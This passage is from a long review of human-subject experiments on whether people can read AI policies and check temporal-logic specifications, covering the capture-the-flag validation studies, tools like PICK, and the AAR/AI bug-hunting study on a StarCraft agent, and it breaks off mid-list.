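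The spacecraft game would have been a better setting for a human study, because its features are physical quantities. *ReShap*'s tree for one agent fires the main engine when the craft is falling quickly and not rotating much anticlockwise. People can ask whether that rule is sensible, and what the craft should do if it is falling quickly while tilted. The researchers could have asked participants those questions as well as giving them the tracing task, which both 2026 papers take from Kohler and colleagues.

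### Trust ratings without a right answer

Both papers also describe a "trust calibration task", but in two different ways. In the methods sections, participants watch paired clips of the original network and the readable policy playing the game, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. In the experiments sections, participants give one overall rating of the tree after the four tracing questions, from "very low trust" to "very high trust". *ReShap*'s appendix includes stills from clips it describes as used in the study, but only one chart of trust ratings, so it is unclear which version of the task produced those ratings.

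Neither version has a correct answer. A rating of 4 means that the participant generally has confidence in the tree's decisions, but whether that confidence is justified depends on how good those decisions are. Everyone rated the same tree, so the study could not test whether ratings change with a tree's quality. If half the participants gave it a 5 and the other half a 2, at least one group misjudged it, but the study has no standard for deciding which. High ratings would show that people trust the tree, but not whether their trust is well calibrated.

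The paired clips come closer, because they offer a comparison. *ReShap*'s tree earned almost exactly the same reward as the network, so a well-calibrated viewer should trust the two about equally, but so would a viewer who can't tell good play from bad. The researchers could have distinguished these viewers by adding clips of an agent they knew to be worse. They already had such agents in Ms. Pacman, where the linear formulas they extracted from two networks kept only 64.3% and 41.9% of the original reward. If participants had trusted those agents less, their ratings would have been evidence that trust follows performance.

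A simpler addition would have been to ask participants how confident they were in each of their four traces. Those questions do have right answers, so the researchers could have compared confidence with accuracy. But this would have measured how well people know when they have misread a tree, and a participant can be rightly certain that they read a policy correctly even when the policy is bad.

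## Judging whether a set of rules is safe: the first capture-the-flag experiment

The participants in the driving and tracing experiments predicted an agent's actions. In 2023, Siu and colleagues tested validation instead, asking 62 participants to judge whether each specification for a robot playing capture the flag guaranteed a win. On average, the participants were right 45% of the time. Calling every specification valid would have made them right about 50% of the time.

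### "Always" and "eventually"

The specifications were formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating how quantities such as position and speed may change over time. Two operators do most of the work, and each comes with a time window:

- G[a,b] p means that p is *always* true from time a to time b.
- F[a,b] p means that p is *eventually* true, at one or more moments from time a to time b.

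The letters stand for "globally" and "finally". Siu and colleagues quote an example that another team's program learned from data:

```
(A and B) or (not A and C)

A = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
B = G[473,490] (v_y >= 3.31)
C = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)
```

A means "from time 470 to time 491, z is always below 1.69", and C means "at some time between 473 and 491, y is below 10.54". The whole formula requires B to be true if A is true, and C to be true if A is false.

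Being able to read a formula aloud is not the same as knowing what it permits. Suppose a robot starts in its home region and has to fetch a flag and bring it back without touching a red opponent. Here is a made-up specification for it:

```
G[0,20] (robot is clear of red)
F[0,20] (robot is at the flag)
```

A robot that walks to the flag and stops there satisfies both lines but doesn't win. Adding F[0,20] (robot is at home) doesn't help, because the robot is already at home at time 0. A nested version, F[0,20] (robot is at the flag and F[0,20] (robot is at home)), forces the robot to return, because the inner window starts when it reaches the flag. But a robot that reaches the flag at time 20 may not get home until time 40, and the rule about red stops applying at time 20. All three versions are short, and it is easy to picture the robot winning under each of them.

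### Thirty cases and three possible answers

Each participant judged a random 30 of the researchers' 60 cases. A case consisted of a starting position on a grid and a specification for the blue team. To win, blue had to reach a flag and return it to its home region while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- valid
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy the specification
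- invalid, because a plan can satisfy the specification and still lose

They then rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

Participants saw specifications in three formats across the test. One was the raw formula. Another replaced the symbols with English, put each statement on its own line and indented the nested parts. The last was a decision tree with the statements as its tests. This tree sorts plans by whether they satisfy the specification, whereas the trees in the driving and tracing experiments were policies, which give an action for each state.

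Siu and colleagues recruited participants from a pool of volunteers from the general public and by emailing research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and checks systems mathematically. Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods and explained their ratings. The researchers lowered some ratings after reading the explanations, because a few participants had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. This left 13 people familiar with the field (4 or 5 on the five-point scale) and 49 who were not.

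Before the test, everyone learned the rules of the game, the notation and how to read the trees, and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each right answer, with another $25 for the best score.

### Why one in three is the wrong baseline

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would expect to get 15 right, and would have earned about a dollar more than the average participant. Someone who guessed at random among the three possible answers would expect to get 10 right.

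The one-in-three figure is for a guesser who picks all three answers equally often. A guesser who chooses "valid" more often does better. Suppose someone ignores the specifications, answers "valid" 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the two kinds of invalid. They will be right on 80% of the valid cases and 10% of the invalid ones, which averages 45%. The participants also averaged 45%, so their average alone is no evidence that they could tell valid specifications from invalid ones.

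It also doesn't show that they did worse than someone who always approves. The standard error of the average is about 0.8 answers, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 15.

The scoring may also somewhat understate how well participants would do in practice. Suppose a specification allows a loss, and a participant rejects it because they think no plan can satisfy it. Their answer is scored as wrong, but in practice rejecting the specification would still keep it out of use. Siu and colleagues do not report how often participants correctly accepted or rejected a specification, whatever their reason. Always answering "valid" would still score 50% on that simpler measure, and participants may have done better.

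Participants' scores also varied more than luck can explain. If everyone had the same 45% chance on every question, the standard deviation would be about 9 percentage points, but it was 20. Some participants were probably much better at the task than average.

### A tendency to approve

Participants gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones when the specification was valid (d = 0.82), but significantly more wrong answers than right ones when it allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention an effect of 0.8 or more in either direction is large.

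The paper shows the underlying counts in a chart, but the overall accuracy of 45% limits what they can be. Because half the cases were valid, 45% is the average of people's accuracy on valid cases and their accuracy on invalid ones. People were right on more than 50% of the valid cases, so they must have been right on less than about 41% of the invalid ones. If they were right on 60% of the valid cases, they would have been right on about 31% of the invalid ones, slightly below what random guessing would get.

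Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. It is worrying in a reviewer because approving a bad specification lets the failure happen, which is worse than wasting an engineer's time by rejecting a good one.

Siu and colleagues note that the bias matches older findings that people take longer to process negative information and prefer to leave things as they are. They suggest that the error rate was high on specifications that allowed a loss because people may have been satisficing, or settling for the first option that seems good enough. A participant might imagine one plan that obeys the rules, see that it wins and answer "valid" without considering other plans.

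But careful participants could produce the same pattern, because anyone who searches hard for a losing plan and doesn't find one will also answer "valid". People who stop at the first winning plan might only need to be told to look for a losing one, but people who already look and fail need better training or a tool that finds losing plans for them.

The cases that no plan could satisfy might help separate some of these explanations. Someone who looks for a single winning plan should do fairly well on them, because there is none to find, while someone who approves almost everything should do badly. The paper highlights the high error rate on the cases that allowed a loss, which fits satisficing, but its text reports no separate test for the cases with no possible plan.

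Siu and colleagues cite earlier work by Vinter, who found similar biases among computer scientists checking specifications in Z, another formal language. But in their 2024 follow-up, Siu and colleagues detected no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the size of the bias may depend on the task.

The 2023 paper suggests showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't simply approve whatever they are shown. This might well raise scores, but a real reviewer often has only one specification, and if they have several, all of them may be faulty.

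### Confidence was almost no guide

Participants' confidence would have been little help in choosing which answers to recheck. Siu and colleagues compared each participant's average confidence on right answers with their average confidence on wrong ones. Confidence was higher on right answers, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005), so it is probably not zero, but it was tiny (d = 0.09). If the averages follow bell curves, a randomly chosen participant's average confidence on right answers would exceed another's average confidence on wrong answers about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

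Among the 49 people unfamiliar with formal methods, the effect was 0.123. The 13 people who were familiar with them were very confident, and the researchers detected no difference between their confidence when they were right and when they were wrong.

Greater familiarity was weakly associated with higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.279, so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's ranking. Scores also varied considerably among the familiar participants. MIT News (2023) reported that people with previous training did only slightly better than novices. It is therefore fair to call the experts overconfident as a group, although "very confident" on a five-point scale doesn't correspond to an exact chance of being right.

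It is less clear that expertise makes calibration worse. With 13 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as the one among novices. A year later, Siu and colleagues wrote that expertise "decouples accuracy from confidence", but these data don't support a claim that strong. Confidence and accuracy were barely connected among the novices either.

### No detected effect of format or complexity

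Participants did not do significantly better with the text or the tree than with the raw formula. By contrast, in Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving experiment, people who saw a tree predicted the car's actions better than people who saw a text.

This result limits how large the difference between formats is likely to be, though it can't show that there is none. Participants gave 1,860 answers. If the three formats were equally common, each accounts for about 620, and the margin of error on the gap between two formats is roughly five or six percentage points. A lead of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the tree's 31-point lead over the simplified text in the driving experiment would almost certainly have shown up.

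It may also be that format matters only to people who are already doing the task properly. Someone who stops at the first winning plan just finds that plan faster when the layout is clearer.

After the test, participants tended to prefer the text, though the differences in ratings were small. They disagreed most about the tree, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest. As in the driving experiment, the format people preferred did not make them more accurate.

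The text's failure to help is relevant to newer proposals. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to turn written requirements into formulas, and people without training then have to judge whether each formula means what they intended. To help them, it proposes a short explanation of each formula in words and a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. The explanations link parts of the formula to the original requirement, which the 2023 text did not do, so they may work better. But the 2023 result is a good reason to measure people's judgements before relying on them.

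Siu and colleagues measured a specification's complexity by how deeply its parts were nested (two to four levels) and by its number of symbols (17 to 49). Neither had a significant effect. There was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex specifications, and the researchers suspect that stronger influences masked it. The range of complexity was also narrow. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were no more than a paragraph of text and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system", so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would do worse with a specification of realistic length.

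### Twenty-five papers, no tests with people

Before running the experiment, Siu and colleagues checked whether anyone had tested the claim that temporal logic is interpretable. They searched a scientific database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search found 38 papers, and 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited relevant social science, but none built it into their methods. None of the 25 asked anyone other than the authors to interpret the specifications.

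The sample is small and comes from one database, but the researchers read and scored the papers, so the finding is probably sound for those papers. Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse precise semantics with interpretability to humans. A formula can have exactly one meaning and still be hard to understand.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a later survey that Siu co-wrote, covers explainable AI as a whole. The researchers found 18,254 papers on the subject and confirmed a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and would have missed any study described in other words. They also cite smaller surveys with much higher rates. One found that about a fifth of 300 papers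 evaluated their methods with users, and another found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning. But they point out that even if they had undercounted by a factor of ten, the rate would be only 7%.

The human studies they found were often weak. Some did little more than ask people whether they thought a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. An experiment with right and wrong answers, like the one on capture the flag, is unusual even in this small group.

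### Checking one plan is much easier

The closest earlier experiments used linear temporal logic, which also has "always" and "eventually" but no numerical time windows. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) showed people a formula and one run, such as a sequence of coloured lights turning on and off, and asked whether the run satisfied the formula. They asked 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and later 11 more students who reasoned aloud. Of the 728 answers, they traced 82, or 11%, to a recognisable misconception.

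Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers to look for the same bias, separating the runs that satisfied the formula from those that violated it. People were more accurate than in capture the flag, partly because they had two options instead of three and had all studied the logic. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every group of questions except the violating runs in the think-aloud round. The first group of students also seemed to find violating runs harder. Siu and colleagues see a parallel with the affirmation bias in their own experiment.

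The parallel is weak, because a single misunderstood word, "until", could explain much of it. In this logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but many students thought that x could stay true forever instead. Someone who believes this will accept a run in which y never happens, even though the formula forbids it. This misconception accounts for 9 of the 14 found in the think-aloud round, so these students may have had no general tendency to say yes.

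*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reported that experts at a research symposium were wrong on only 8% of questions about single runs. Students who had attended lectures and done homework on the logic were wrong on 2% or 3%. Trained people can evidently check one run against a formula very well. Validation may be so much harder because they also have to think up the runs.

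Siu and colleagues could have tested this by also asking participants about single plans. If participants had judged single plans well but whole specifications badly, that would have shown that they understood the rules but could not search through what the rules allowed. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the errors came from misreading the rules.

### Novices, a toy game and little training

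The most obvious objection to the experiment is that most participants were novices, and few companies would let a randomly chosen member of the public approve a robot's specification. Siu and colleagues reply that most people who use robots will have no training in formal methods, and that people who call specifications interpretable seldom say for whom. This is a fair answer to the broad claim that specifications are "human-interpretable", but a weaker one to the narrower claim that specialists can check them, because the evidence on specialists comes from 13 people.

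Novices can use temporal logic for other purposes. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface to describe an agent's behaviour in formal queries and understood the results, though some misunderstood or ignored the constraints. Their task was also easier in one important respect, because they could specify the behaviour they wanted to see without having to rule out everything else.

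The game was artificial, but some of its simplifications made the task easier. The opponents stood still, the rules were short, and winning had an exact definition. When winning is defined exactly, a program called a model checker can often judge whether the rules are safe without a person's help. Human judgement matters most when nobody has written down exactly what they want. The experiment did not test this case because the researchers needed right answers to score against.

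In other respects, a real reviewer would have an advantage. An engineer who has worked with warehouse robots knows how they tend to fail, and might think of a dangerous plan immediately. They would also have some idea of how often specifications are faulty. But knowing that rate could make an affirmation bias worse. If 95% of the specifications that reach a reviewer are valid, someone who approves everything will be right 95% of the time but catch none of the bad ones.

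The stakes were also different. Participants lost 67 cents whether they approved a losing specification or rejected a winning one. Someone who expected to be blamed for an accident might search harder for a losing plan, so Siu and colleagues suggest testing penalties. They do not estimate how accurately people would validate real robots.

The objection about training seems the most serious. The task was new to all participants, including the experts, and they had some instruction and a few practice questions before they began. Researchers in formal methods usually write specifications or prove things about them, and rarely search them by hand for loopholes. Siu and colleagues suggest that auditors, lawyers and quality inspectors may have more relevant experience, but did not recruit any.

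More training in the notation might not be enough. Vinter found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training, and that short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of an online tutor got 23% of 2,261 questions wrong, even though the questions covered only single runs and translations from English. Practice in looking for plans that obey the rules and still lose would be closer to what validation requires, and the 2024 follow-up tried a version of it.

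## Making people test the rules before they judge: the second capture-the-flag experiment

If people approve specifications too readily, it might help to make them produce evidence before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, with 55 participants and a new version of the capture-the-flag game. Some participants had to draw paths that obeyed the rules before they judged whether the rules guaranteed a win. They took about twice as long as people who only judged, and were right 66% or 67% of the time, compared with 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

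### Three winning paths or one losing path

The idea comes from teaching, where "active learning" means that students do something with the material instead of only reading or listening. Freeman and others reviewed 225 studies in 2014 and found that active learning improved students' performance in science, engineering and mathematics courses and made them less likely to fail.

In the new game, a blue robot on a grid wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red opponent. The opponents stand still, as before, but the game is simpler because the robot no longer has to carry anything home. Each participant judged ten specifications, each with its own map, and rated their confidence after every answer. At least one path satisfied each specification, so the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid".

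The specifications used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY in place of symbols, and constrained the robot's position on the grid (for example, "X < 4") within stated times. Hurley and colleagues avoided rules about the robot's distance from the goal or from red, because a rule like "always stay more than two spaces from red" would make the answer too obvious. Participants therefore had to use the map to work out what the coordinates allowed.

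The three groups differed in what they had to do before answering:

- The control group only judged.
- The unchecked group drew three rule-abiding paths that win before answering "valid", or one rule-abiding path that loses before answering "invalid". Nobody told them whether their paths really obeyed the rules.
- The checked group had the same task, but a program rejected any path that broke the rules. After three failed attempts in a row, participants could give up and guess, and the researchers scored the guess as wrong.

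Another four people did the unchecked version while thinking aloud, and the researchers analysed their results separately. Everyone had scratch paper, so some of the control group may have sketched paths too. Participants earned $15 plus $2 for each right answer.

### More time, about the same accuracy

| Group | People | Gave up | Accuracy (mean ± SD) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 19.9 minutes |
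| Unchecked drawing | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36.3 minutes |
| Checked drawing | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40.4 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Both drawing groups took significantly longer than the control group, but the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.453). The paper reports the test statistic as F(2, 42) = 0.0804, which would give a p value of about 0.92. A value of 0.804 would give 0.45, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The 42 degrees of freedom also imply 45 participants, but the table leaves 43 after exclusions. Neither discrepancy would make the difference in accuracy significant.

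The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from drawing. Together, the drawing groups scored about 4.5 points higher than the control group, with a margin of error of about nine points, so drawing could plausibly have lowered accuracy by as much as five points or raised it by as much as fourteen.

The exclusions may also hide some of the benefit, since keeping reviewers from giving up is useful even if it doesn't make them more accurate. After the experiment, Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people they judged to have given up, based on how quickly they answered, nonsensical paths, or repeated use of the option to give up. Four of the eight were in the control group and only one was in the checked group. If all eight had scored 50%, including them would widen the gap between those two groups from five points to about seven.

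We can't easily tell from these data who is good at validation. With ten questions and a 65% chance of getting each right, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is what the researchers observed. In the 2023 experiment, scores varied about twice as much as luck would explain. Education and familiarity with formal methods did not significantly predict accuracy, as we might expect with scores this noisy and only seven participants rating their familiarity above 3 out of 5. Experience in science and engineering correlated with higher scores in the control group (r = 0.599, p = 0.030), but not significantly after a correction for testing three groups. Drawing may have helped people with less of that experience, but the control group had too few of them to test this.

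All three groups did significantly better than 50%, which Hurley and colleagues describe as some minimal ability to validate. But 50% is the right baseline only if about half the specifications were valid or if people guessed "valid" and "invalid" equally often. The paper and its appendix don't give the number of valid specifications, and refer to the supplementary material for the full list. If six of the ten were valid, someone who always answered "valid" would score 60%, nearly as high as the control group. People were not significantly more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones, which counts against a strong tendency to approve everything.

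### Why a few good paths prove so little

A small made-up grid shows the difficulty. The robot starts at S and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. It loses if it enters R.

```
.  .  .  G
.  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
S  .  .  R
```

The specification's only rule is that the robot is at G at step 6. Getting there takes three moves right and three moves up, which uses all six steps, so the permitted paths are the 20 possible orders of those moves. Only one of them, three moves right followed by three moves up, goes through R, and that path makes the specification invalid.

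Drawing the path through R is enough to show that the specification is invalid. Drawing three winning paths leaves 17 others unchecked, and three different paths picked at random would all win 85% of the time. To show that a specification is valid by examples alone, a person would have to draw every permitted path. That is feasible here but not in the experiment, where four directions and 30 steps give about 10^18 sequences of moves before the rules exclude any. A person there has to make an argument instead, for instance that the rules keep the robot in the top two rows until it is past the opponent.

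The three paths in the experiment were weaker evidence than three random ones, because participants were told to find winning paths. A person can find three winning paths in the small grid without learning anything about the other paths. Most bad specifications that anyone would seriously propose allow plenty of good behaviour, so requiring three winning paths will seldom stop a reviewer from approving them.

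### Obeying the rules and getting the answer wrong

Hurley and colleagues expected people who drew rule-abiding paths to judge better, since the drawings showed that they had understood the rules. These people were more often right than others on valid specifications (p = 6.25 × 10⁻⁵) but more often wrong on invalid ones (p = 4.03 × 10⁻⁸).

Of the two possible answers, "valid" is right for a valid specification and wrong for an invalid one, so in both cases drawing rule-abiding paths was associated with answering "valid". The researchers suggest that drawing may focus people too much on one part of what the rules allow. After drawing three paths that obey the rules and win, a participant may feel that they have checked the specification.

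But the pattern could also arise if drawing had no effect on anyone's judgement. On a valid specification, every losing path breaks the rules by definition, so a participant who draws one and wrongly answers "invalid" must have broken the rules. On an invalid specification, a participant might ignore a rule, walk the robot into red and correctly answer "invalid", even though that path doesn't show the specification is invalid. Some participants may also have decided on "valid" first and drawn the three paths only because the program required them.

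If drawing winning paths misleads people, the drawing groups should have approved more invalid specifications than the control group. The paper doesn't report this comparison, which would help separate these explanations.

Many paths broke the rules. In the unchecked group, 34% did not satisfy the specification, although participants had been told that they must. Some missed a time limit by one step, some ignored whole parts of the specification, and some were too short to mean anything. In the checked group, the program rejected 108 of 506 paths, or 21%. The 2023 experiment did not show how many errors came from misreading the rules, and these figures suggest that misreading is a substantial problem. Correcting it path by path didn't obviously help, however, since the checked group was only one point more accurate than the unchecked group. That fits the view that the harder part of validation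 is thinking of the dangerous path, but with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a benefit of ten points.

The checked group's 67% average may hide the fact that almost all its errors were of the dangerous kind, approving an invalid specification. The paper describes the program as checking paths against the rules, but doesn't say whether it also checked that a path offered as a losing one really lost. If it did, participants should have been unable to reject a valid specification, because no path that follows its rules loses. All their errors would then have been approvals of invalid specifications, apart from the eight questions on which people gave up. If half the specifications were invalid, a 67% score would mean that people approved more than half of the invalid ones.

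Feedback did make the task more bearable. Fourteen participants mentioned confusion or frustration in their comments afterwards, and one called the process "mind boggling". Of these, eight had drawn paths without feedback, five were in the control group and one was in the checked group.

### Confidence was no better a guide

Hurley and colleagues also predicted that drawing would improve calibration. Average confidence did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.699), and no group was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The unchecked group came closest, with p = 0.040 against a corrected threshold of about 0.017, and in the appendix they call drawing without feedback a promising way to improve calibration. This seems optimistic, because the checked group did the same exercise with more information and showed no such effect, so the result may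 well be chance.

People who were more confident on average tended to score higher overall. The correlations were positive in all three groups and reached 0.55 in the control group, but none was significant after correction.

Participants with more experience in science and engineering were more confident both when they were right (r = 0.320) and when they were wrong (r = 0.530). According to the appendix, better performance justifies their confidence, but experience did not significantly predict accuracy in the main analysis. The correlation with confidence when wrong is more worrying for someone deciding whose approvals to recheck. It resembles the expert overconfidence in the 2023 study, though here the experience was in technical fields generally.

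### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

Average accuracy rose from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024, but drawing paths can't have caused most of the rise, because the control group drew nothing and still got 62%.

Part of the 20-point gap comes from the number of answer options, because guessing works better with two than with three. If people know some answers and guess evenly on the rest, a score of 45% with three options means they know about 18% of the answers, and a score of 65% with two options means they know 30%. The gap then shrinks to 12 points, though this calculation is crude because the people in the first experiment probably did not guess evenly. The scoring also changed, so that participants who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason got credit in 2024 but not in 2023.

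Other changes make the tasks hard to compare. The 2024 game was simpler. Its specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49, but they always used English words for the operators. The interface and participants were also different, and each participant judged ten cases instead of thirty. Someone would have to give both groups the same specifications to find out whether people had become better at validation. Hurley and colleagues don't claim an improvement, and they say accuracy between 60% and 70% would be unacceptable for most real uses.

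They also acknowledge that one session may be too short. Much of the research showing strong effects of active learning followed students for a semester or more. Participants in this experiment got a tutorial and some practice questions, and the ten judgements served as both a lesson and a test. People might do much better if they practised for weeks and got an explanation of each loophole they missed.

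### Letting a program find the awkward cases

One participant described a better strategy than drawing winning paths: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get itself tagged, the participant asked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. In the small grid, this person would head straight for R and find the losing path almost immediately. Hurley and colleagues recommend training people to look for such edge cases, where a path obeys the rules but defeats their purpose. They also propose software that finds these cases and shows them to the reviewer.

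Their proposal uses robustness, a number from signal temporal logic that measures by what margin a run satisfies or breaks a formula. For a rule that a car's speed must always stay at or below 120, robustness is 120 minus the highest speed reached. A run that peaks at 118 has a robustness of 2, and one that peaks at 130 has a robustness of −10 and breaks the rule. The software would look for a varied set of runs with robustness just above zero, which the rule barely permits, and a person would judge whether they are acceptable.

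Existing tools already routinely search by robustness for runs that violate a specification. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a language model had to make a simulated car break that same speed rule. It chose full throttle and no braking, and the first simulation broke the rule. A reviewer, however, needs runs that satisfy the specification and are still bad.

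Barely permitted runs should expose limits that are set slightly wrong. If a rule for the highway car requires a gap of at least 5 m, the software would show the car 5.1 m behind a lorry at full speed, and most drivers would object. Such runs are less likely to expose a missing rule. In the small grid, the path through R reaches G at step 6, as the other 19 paths do, so it has the same robustness and the software would not single it out. People would see a failure like this only if the software happened to include it while varying the runs, and a varied sample from 10^18 sequences can easily miss a rare failure.

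Specialists already use examples to check specifications. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study of people who prove programs correct, reports that some compare their specifications with concrete test cases. One interviewee found specifications "harder to understand than the code". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples of what a formula permits, so that its author can notice where the formula differs from what they meant. The researchers found it useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, despite their background in logic. This is encouraging, but it is the users' own opinion, a kind of evidence that has proved unreliable elsewhere.

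Nobody seems to have tested the proposal itself on robot specifications by October 2026. The nearest experiment is in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, who built PICK, a tool for people who ask a language model to write a formula. PICK obtains several candidate formulas, typically about four, and computes concrete cases on which they disagree. The user accepts or rejects each case. PICK drops a candidate after two judgements against it, and selects the last one left if at least one accepted case supports it.

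Suppose the candidates for the small grid are "at step 6, the robot is at G" and "at step 6, the robot is at G, and it never enters R". Only one of the 20 paths that reach G on time goes through R, so the candidates differ only on that path, and PICK would show it to the user. The program does the searching that people found hard, and the user only has to recognise a bad path.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on text-matching patterns, access-control rules (which determine who may use a file or service) and linear temporal logic. People judged patterns and access-control rules significantly more accurately with PICK than by inspecting the candidates directly. For temporal logic, novices using PICK did as well as participants trained in the field. This is the best evidence so far that computed cases help people check formal rules, and it fits Greenman and colleagues' finding that trained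 people rarely misjudge a single run.

People still make mistakes on single cases. In early trials, one judgement against a candidate eliminated it, and many participants eliminated every candidate, so the tool now requires two. PICK also depends on how the candidates differ. If they all leave out the rule about R, they all permit the losing path, and there is no disagreement to make the program show that path.

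## Hunting for known bugs in a game agent's search tree

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) left more of the search for bugs to people than PICK does. They showed 65 experienced strategy-game players how an agent had reached two of its decisions, in a display that contained ten known bugs. Players who followed a fixed sequence of questions found about 23% of the bugs, while players who had the same display without the full sequence found 8%.

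### How the agent chooses what to buy

The agent plays Tug-of-War, a game that the researchers built inside the strategy game StarCraft II. Two computer players face each other across a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player can pick one lane and buy buildings there. Each building produces one soldier per round, and the soldiers march towards the enemy base and fight without orders. Of the three types of soldier, marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

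Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe how the agent makes each purchase:

1. An action ranker scores the purchases the agent can afford, and the agent keeps the best 20. It keeps ten possible purchases for the opponent in the same way.
2. A transition model predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later for each of the 200 combinations.
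3. From each predicted state, the agent repeats these steps with five purchases of its own and three of the opponent's. This gives 3,000 possible states one minute ahead.
4. An evaluation function estimates the agent's chance of winning from each of those states.
5. The agent passes the estimates back up the tree, assuming at each step that the opponent will make the purchase that is worst for the agent.

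A made-up example with one round and two options shows the last step. The percentages are the agent's estimated chances of winning.

| Agent buys | Opponent buys marines | Opponent buys banelings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marine building | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| An immortal building | 80% | 70% | 70% |

The value of each purchase is the lower of its two estimates, so the agent buys the immortal building. If the evaluation function wrongly gives 99% instead of 60% for the marine building, that building's value rises to 90% and the agent buys it instead. If the function gives 99% instead of 90%, the value stays at 60% and the agent's choice doesn't change. Both wrong predictions are faults, but a fault may never cause a visible failure.

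This search tree records the calculation behind one decision, and the agent builds a new tree each round. It is not a readable policy like the decision trees in earlier experiments, which cover every state. Fidelity is not a concern, because the tree is the calculation itself rather than a copy of it. But its predictions come from neural networks that nobody can read, so a person can find out which prediction is wrong but not why the network made it.

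### A wrong prediction on the screen

Participants saw five of the 20 purchases the agent had considered: the two it ranked highest, the two it ranked lowest and one from the middle. For each purchase, the display showed small maps of the predicted states from left to right, followed by an estimated chance of winning.

In one of the bugs, the enemy has just bought its only building that produces immortals. The next map, 30 seconds later, shows two enemy immortals in that building's lane. This is impossible because a building produces only one soldier per round. To spot the bug, a reader has to remember this rule and compare the number of buildings with the number of soldiers.

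Other bugs are in the estimated chances of winning. In one pair of rows, the agent's estimated chance is above 99% if it buys one marine building, but only 0.1% if it buys two. One extra building shouldn't lower the chance that much. The researchers had exaggerated this bug, but the trained agent makes mistakes of this size on its own. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) shows two purchases that differ by one marine unit and have estimates of 98.7% and 0.5%.

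In one respect, finding such a bug is easier than judging a specification, because the bad step is already somewhere on the screen. People only need to know the rules of the game to recognise it.

### A review procedure from the army

The US Army devised After-Action Review in the mid-1970s as a debriefing method for training exercises. In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (2020), Mai, Khanna and colleagues adapted it for assessing agents as After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). Dodge, Anderson and colleagues explain in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a 2021 summary of the research, that the method was adapted because people in earlier studies had used up much of their energy inventing a way to work through the explanations while still trying to understand the agent.

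In AAR/AI, a facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's goal. For each decision, the reviewer says what should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what they would change. At the end, they draw lessons from the decisions as a whole.

Khanna and colleagues ran the first experiment that compared people with and without this procedure. The participants had at least ten hours' experience with similar games and had never taken a class in AI. The researchers assigned them by coin toss, 33 to the AAR/AI group and 32 to the control group. Each participant joined a two-hour video call, took a 30-to-40-minute tutorial, and received a $20 gift card.

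Everyone watched a replay that paused before each of two chosen decisions. They predicted the agent's purchase, watched what it did and described it. Then they opened the search tree, clicked on anything that looked wrong and explained the problem. They had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision. The AAR/AI group's task differed in three ways:

- They also wrote why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, both after the replay and for each problem they reported.
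- They could give each problem a short label.
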